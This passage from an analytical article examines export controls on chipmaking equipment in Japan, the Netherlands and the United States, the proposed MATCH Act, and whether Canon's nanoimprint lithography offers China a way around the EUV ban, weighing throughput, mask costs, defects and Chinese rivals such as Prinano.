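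Japan's controls on 23 items took effect in July 2023. From 1 September, the Dutch government required licences for the more precise immersion machines, certain deposition equipment and EUV pellicles. In October, the US revised its own equipment controls (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The revision claimed US jurisdiction over somewhat less precise immersion machines, with a same-machine overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nm, if they contained any American parts. An ally could take over the licensing by adding the machines to its own control list.

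The allies did so within a year. The Dutch government extended its own licensing to those machines on 7 September 2024, and Japan's new limit of 2.4 nm for immersion machines took effect the next day. BIS had published a rule on other advanced technologies on 6 September. Its title described the controls as consistent with those of "international partners". Under the rule, exporters could ship some chipmaking equipment without a licence to countries with equivalent controls.

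Controls on imprint machines followed a similar sequence. BIS published its two overlay entries in December 2024, and Japan's entry for machines with an overlay of 4.0 nm or less took effect in May 2025. The Japanese entry covers the same range as the two American ones together, but the licensing rules differ. Japan requires a licence for every destination and treats machines above and below 1.5 nm alike, whereas the United States varies its requirements with the machine's precision, the country and the buyer.

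The Netherlands applies the European Union's common list of dual-use goods, which has the same 45 nm imprint entry as the American list, under the same number. A company would therefore need a licence to export such a machine from the Netherlands to China. The extra Dutch controls of 2023 and 2024 cover the kinds of equipment that Dutch companies sell, mainly ASML's immersion machines, and did not add an imprint entry like Japan's.

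### The MATCH Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act, would press the allies to match US licence refusals as well as US control lists. The bill would cover Canon's machine in two ways, although the text introduced on 2 April 2026 does not mention nanoimprint. It includes all chipmaking equipment that already needs a licence for any destination in China, including machines under 3B001.f.2. It also presumes that everything in 3B001 and 3B993 is covered.

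US agencies could decide that particular items in the second route's entries should not count, but the first route has no such exception. Removing imprint machines from the bill's scope would therefore probably require Congress to change the text or BIS to drop the 45 nm licence requirement before the bill became law.

The bill would require a policy of denial for covered equipment throughout China, including for installation, repair and software updates. The only general exception is for existing factories owned by companies based outside China and the other countries of concern. This exception could matter for imprint because the technology is best suited to flash memory, which South Korea's Samsung makes in Xi'an, China.

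American officials would have 150 days to persuade allied governments to adopt the same controls or others with the same practical effect. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps. After that, the US government would have to impose the controls itself on equipment from any country that had not complied, either by claiming jurisdiction over the machines or by restricting essential components already under US law. The goods that could come under US law include foreign goods with any controlled American content and goods containing chips presumed to depend on US technology. Canon's exemption, which now leaves most decisions to METI, would lose its value unless METI adopted a policy of refusal.

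The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to the American Institute of Physics's legislative tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. The Senate companion bill, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, has sponsors from both parties and went to the Banking Committee. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes an amendment that dropped a blanket ban on one kind of etching equipment but kept the core of the bill.

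The MATCH Act's best chance of becoming law is now the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) quotes the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, telling parliament on 26 November that linking the act to the defence bill had made its adoption much more likely. His priority was to have the act removed from the bill. As of 2 December, Congress had not enacted it.

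The Dutch government objects to the method more than to the idea of controls. It had lobbied against the bill since June, and in November it called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". The government also has a commercial motive. The bill would cover every immersion machine regardless of overlay, including models that the current Dutch thresholds leave out, and the government thinks this would hurt European industry (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

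Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said afterwards that allies should agree on controls rather than have them imposed. He also said Europe's existing controls were effective and there was "no leakage". The bill's sponsors take the opposite view, since their text refers to adversaries "exploiting gaps in the current export control regime".

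The governments that Xinhua names as opponents are all European. Tokyo would face the same 150-day deadline, and the choice about imprint machines would be mainly Japan's. METI already requires a licence for Canon's machine, so it could comply without a new list entry, but it would have to refuse Chinese applications instead of deciding them case by case.

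## Is nanoimprint a way round the EUV ban?

The argument that nanoimprint is a loophole, and that governments should close it, rests on four premises:

1. The law lets Canon sell its imprint machine to Chinese chipmakers.
2. Canon would sell it to them, and the Japanese government would allow the sale.
3. The machine can do the work of an EUV machine in volume production.
4. Chinese chipmakers cannot get the method elsewhere, so stopping Canon would keep it out of China.

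Strictly, a loophole is a gap in the text of a rule. If METI approved an application from a Chinese factory, the decision might be a mistake, but the rule would have worked as written. If a Chinese company built its own imprint machine, no machine would cross a border, so a licence requirement for machines would not apply.

### The supposed gap in the law

Soon after the launch, The Economist argued in *Canon tries to break ASML's grip on chipmaking tools* that Canon was free to supply China for the time being because US restrictions did not "explicitly cover nanoimprint technology". The writer assumed that US export controls keep EUV machines out of China and did not consider any other country's rules.

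That reasoning was wrong even in 2023. Canon ships from Japan, where the 45 nm entry for imprint machines was already in force. The statement about US restrictions was probably wrong too, since the US list very likely had its own 45 nm entry by then. The article had better grounds for calling it unclear whether the machines contain enough American know-how to come under US law, which is still hard to judge from outside Canon.

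Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the curbs Tokyo had expanded in July "do not explicitly name nanoimprint lithography", according to the article text a reader posted beneath Slashdot's *Canon's Advanced Chip Machines To Cost a Fraction of ASML's Best* (2023). The 23 items do not name it, but another part of Japan's control list does. Tom's Hardware repeated Bloomberg's point in *Canon's Nanoimprint Litho Tool Could Disrupt Wafer Fab Equipment Market* and suggested that the embargo on ASML's machines could create a niche for Canon.

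In January 2024, the Financial Times came to the sounder conclusion that Japan's own export controls would make sales to China difficult, though it noted that some analysts had hoped for them. The article is available from Yole Group as *Canon aims to ship low-cost ‘stamp’ machine this year to disrupt chipmaking*.

The belief that export controls leave a gap for nanoimprint has persisted despite changes in the law. In June 2026, 虎嗅网 wrote that Japan had not yet put imprint equipment separately on its strictest control list. By then, Japan's 4 nm entry, which covers only imprint machines, had been in force for a year.

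Koch and Patel make a better argument. They accept that US rules restrict the machine and assume that Japanese rules do too, but point out that Japan does not prohibit re-export. A buyer outside China could therefore receive a machine legally and pass it on to a Chinese factory.

This weakness is real but narrow. METI has to license the first shipment whatever the destination, so the scheme needs a buyer that METI has already approved. The country where the machine stands may also require a licence to send it on, as the United States and the Netherlands would. If the recipient is on the part of the US blacklist that covers advanced chipmaking, US law could apply to the transfer too. The weakness is greatest when METI licenses a machine for a harmless user inside China, who then hands it to a chipmaker. METI can attach conditions to the licence, but it would have to discover any breach. Canon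 might notice first, because the new owner would need spare parts and a steady supply of masks.

### Canon's statements and METI's discretion

Fujio Mitarai, then Canon's chief executive, told Bloomberg on 30 October 2023 that he did not expect to be able to sell to China. "My understanding is that exports of anything beyond 14 nanometer technology is banned," he said, "so I don't think we'll be able to sell." Bloomberg published the article on 5 November, and the quotation here comes from text that a reader posted on Slashdot. An official at METI declined to comment on how the controls would affect a particular company or product.

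Mitarai did say that Japan barred exports beyond 14 nm, but the law contains no such rule. Neither Japan's two imprint entries nor its lithography items from July 2023 have a 14 nm threshold. The line-width limit is 45 nm, so an imprint machine that forms 20 nm lines needs a licence, though it would not need one under a 14 nm limit. Mitarai also suggested that sales were banned, but the law only requires a licence.

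Mitarai may have taken the number from the press. When Japan proposed the 23 items, the Taipei Times (2023) reported that they would affect etching machines capable of making "14 and 16-nanometer" chips. Or he may have been thinking of the 14 nm in Canon's specification. Either way, his forecast was more reliable than his stated reason for it.

Canon has since been vaguer. Hiroaki Takeishi, the head of its industrial group, told the Financial Times in January 2024 that the company had little choice but to pay careful attention to the risk of sanctions. "It's come to a point where nobody knows where the risks are," he said. In its integrated report, Canon (2026) lists laws influenced by international politics among the risks to its industrial business, but does not mention China there.

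Canon has reasons to want to sell the imprint machine in China. It has sold chipmaking equipment there since the 1980s, and its Chinese customers include the chipmakers SMIC and YMTC, according to TechNode's *Canon exec shares progress in lithography* (2022). But the customers it has named for the imprint machine are in Japan and the United States, and a sale to a leading Chinese factory could damage its standing with American customers.

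There is no public record of Canon selling the machine to a Chinese buyer, or of METI receiving or refusing an application. This proves little about METI's policy, because METI doesn't comment on individual cases and Canon may never have applied.

METI's decision on an export licence would probably depend on the buyer. YMTC would be the most natural Chinese customer because it makes flash memory, the product best suited to imprint. It would also be one of the hardest to approve, since US rules treat flash memory with 128 or more layers as an advanced chip, and METI appears to have coordinated its newer imprint entry with Washington. A laboratory or a maker of optical parts would be easier to approve, but licensing a sale to one would not give China a substitute for EUV.

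### Output, price and mask life

The imprint machine is slower than an EUV machine but much cheaper. Koch and Patel put a single imprint at about 1.3 seconds, so a wafer with 100 fields takes a little over two minutes. Handling and measurement add about 10 percent, so the machine can process at most 25 wafers an hour. Canon markets the machines in sets of four.

| | Canon imprint machine | ASML EUV machine |
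|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 25 per unit, 100 per set of four | 220 |
| Price | about a tenth of EUV for a set of four (estimate) | more than $150 million |
| Power | about 100 kW | more than 1,000 kW |
| Wafers per mask | about 50 (users), over 500 (Canon) | well over 100,000 |

The output figures are advertised maximums, and both machines would produce less in a factory. The price is uncertain because Mitarai said only that it would have "one digit less" than ASML's. Tom's Hardware took this to mean about $15 million, but taken literally, the phrase could mean anything up to $99 million. Working from their own estimate, Koch and Patel calculate that imprint costs about a quarter as much per wafer as EUV, counting only the cost of the machine.

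Mask costs change that calculation. A photomask costs between $100,000 and $1 million or more. A $1 million photomask used for 100,000 wafers adds $10 to the cost of each. To match that, an imprint mask that lasts for 50 wafers can cost at most $500. If Canon is right that imprint masks last more than ten times as long, the limit rises to about $5,000.

The number of masks is itself a problem. A factory that processes 30,000 wafers a month and uses imprint for ten layers of each would need 300,000 passes a month, which five sets of machines could handle if they ran almost without a break. It would also need 6,000 working masks a month if each lasted for 50 wafers, or up to 600 if Canon's figure is right. A Chinese factory that managed to acquire the machines would still depend on whoever made the masks, and Japan's list covers imprint masks for advanced chips.

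Users' reports of mask life deserve more weight than Canon's. Kioxia and Micron have both tried the technology and would gain from a cheap alternative to EUV, so they have no obvious motive to understate how well it works. But the figure of 50 wafers dates from October 2025, and its public source is Koch and Patel, not a published test.

### Defects

Fine structures on a mask tend to break off after repeated stamping. Each break leaves both a loose particle that can cause more damage and a flaw that the mask prints in every later field. These flaws also print larger than they would in a projection machine. According to 虎嗅网, a 20 nm flaw on an imprint mask prints at 20 nm, whereas a projection machine's fourfold reduction would shrink it to 5 nm.

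Factories normally inspect masks to catch such flaws. Koch and Patel point out that inspecting an imprint mask takes about as long as the mask lasts in production, so each set of four units would need four inspection machines. They think the practical answer is to inspect the master carefully and only a sample of the copies, but finding the right sample could take months or years of trials.

Canon and its customers disagree about how serious nanoimprint's defect problem is. Takeishi said in January 2024 that Canon's technology had "largely resolved" the risk of defects, but he would not give a yield, the share of chips that work. Analysts told the Financial Times that the yield would have to be near 90 percent for nanoimprint to compete with EUV. Koch and Patel quote conference presentations by Kioxia and Micron from the two years to October 2025, one of which called defects "the biggest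 weakness for nanoimprint". None of these remarks includes a defect count.

In the most recent figures, 虎嗅网 reports that Canon has used AI to cut the time for inspecting a whole wafer from 80 hours to one, and the share of defects missed from 3 percent to 0.7 percent. Faster inspection helps engineers trace the cause of defects, but these figures do not measure how many defects the machine produces.

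### Who uses the machine, and for which chips

Canon's customers were still testing the machine in 2026. The company's integrated report says that several chipmakers are evaluating it for memory, logic (processor) chips and optical elements, and a photograph shows one at Kioxia in use for "mass production verification". An article on 虎嗅网 describes the technology as already in high-volume production, but Canon would probably have said so if it were. The same article reports that the South Korean company SK hynix has installed a machine for flash-memory research.

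In September 2024, Canon shipped a nanoimprint tool to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a consortium supported by the University of Texas at Austin, for research and prototypes (Canon, 2024). At the time, Canon hoped to sell 10 to 20 a year within three to five years, according to Bits&Chips' *Canon finds first customer for nanoimprint tool*.

Flash memory is the easiest target for nanoimprint because it has spare cells that can replace faulty ones and it tolerates looser overlay. Canon chose it as the first market, and Dylan Patel predicted in The Economist's article that the machine would be used for memory. But makers of modern flash increase capacity mainly by stacking cells upwards, which doesn't require EUV. A Chinese flash maker with Canon's machine might save money on older light-based steps, but it would not be able to do anything that the EUV ban now prevents.

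If imprint partly replaces EUV in any type of chip in the next few years, it will probably be DRAM. Manufacturers already use EUV for some DRAM layers, and 虎嗅网 reports that Micron hopes to use imprint to make individual layers more cheaply. Canon's overlay is already good enough for all but the most demanding layers.

Using nanoimprint for advanced processors is much further off. They need dozens of closely aligned layers and have less redundancy, so a single flaw is more likely to ruin a chip. Canon's machines also still can't align layers accurately enough for processors. Koch and Patel report that Kioxia and Micron see rough mask edges as a reason to split patterns finer than 20 nm over extra processing steps, which would make imprint less simple. Dai Nippon Printing, whose 10 nm mask is meant for such chips, claims only that it could "replace a portion of the EUV lithography process"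 (van Gerven, 2025, *DNP unveils 10 nm nanoimprint template for next-gen chip production*). 虎嗅网 reports that the company is targeting 4 billion yen in imprint revenue in its 2030 financial year, which is far less than the price of one EUV machine.

Experts disagree about how easily a factory could adopt the method. Shilov, in *Canon delivers first nanoimprint lithography tool to US institute*, considers imprint incompatible with production lines built around light-based machines, so chipmakers would have to design their processes specifically for it. Koch and Patel think the later steps would work the same whichever machine made the pattern. Takeishi expected no major changes to the layout, but thought extra equipment would be needed for cleaning and for making masks.

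Richard Windsor, founder of the research company Radio Free Mobile, told the Financial Times that imprint would already be running in volume if it were superior. The argument is reasonable for companies that can buy EUV machines, but weaker for Chinese ones, which can't. A state-backed chipmaker without EUV might accept a yield that would bankrupt a competitor elsewhere. Koch and Patel, who otherwise dismiss the technology, concede that SMIC or a company linked to Huawei might sensibly try it. Such a company could perhaps make small numbers of advanced chips at great expense, but it would still have to improve on Canon's best overlay results, and money alone wouldn't speed up that work.

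### Imprint machines made in China

Prinano, a company founded in Hangzhou in 2017, is the nearest Chinese equivalent to Canon. Its PL-SR machine uses the same general method as Canon's. According to EEFocus, the machine passed its acceptance test on 1 August 2025 and went to a Chinese maker of specialty chips.

Claims about the resolution of Prinano's machine vary. EEFocus says it has begun to support process development below 20 nm. TrendForce's *China’s Prinano Delivers First Homegrown Nanoimprint Lithography Machine, Challenging Canon* (2025) relays a Chinese report that it can handle line widths below 10 nm, better than Canon's 14 nm. But that report also cautions that finer lines don't make the machine suitable for 5-nm-node processors, and recommends it for flash memory instead.

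In June 2026, Prinano delivered a different kind of machine, the PL-AS, which presses the mask down with a cushion of air. It makes photonic chips, which handle light for uses such as optical communication, on 8-inch wafers for Shenzhen Litra Technology. Prinano claims this costs a tenth as much as using deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines (Liu, 2026, *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*).

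虎嗅网 describes two other manufacturers. Tianren, in Qingdao, can build 30 machines a year and sells mainly to makers of biochips and lenses for augmented-reality glasses. SVG, in Suzhou, builds machines for its own optical products.

| Machine or maker | Claim | Missing from the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Prinano PL-SR | lines below 10 nm, or development below 20 nm | overlay, wafers per hour, defects, mask life |
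| Prinano PL-AS | photonic chips at a tenth of the DUV cost | overlay, wafers per hour, yield |
| Tianren | "precision" below 5 nm | what the precision refers to, overlay |
| SVG | lens parts for augmented reality, not yet in mass production | line width, overlay |

Overlay is the most important omission, because fine lines in a single layer do not show that a machine can align the dozens of layers in a processor. Prinano advertises accurate alignment and the ability to join imprints into larger patterns, but joining patterns side by side is not the same as placing one on top of another. *China's Prinano delivers first domestic nanoimprint litho tool* (van Gerven, 2025) also identifies overlay and throughput as the open questions.

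The photonic chips don't show whether nanoimprint is a way round the EUV ban, because China did not need EUV machines to make them. 虎嗅网 notes that optical and sensor chips usually have fewer than ten layers, and sometimes only three or four, so alignment errors have less chance to build up.

Stopping Canon's sales therefore does not keep nanoimprint out of China, but it probably keeps out the most capable version. Koch and Patel judged Prinano's technology "much less mature" than Canon's in October 2025, though the PL-AS serves a market where the difference hardly matters. The controls may also help Prinano by sparing it competition from Canon. 虎嗅网 recommends domestic machines to Chinese factories partly because the factories can get them. A flash-memory maker that would have preferred Canon's machine may end up funding the development of Prinano's.
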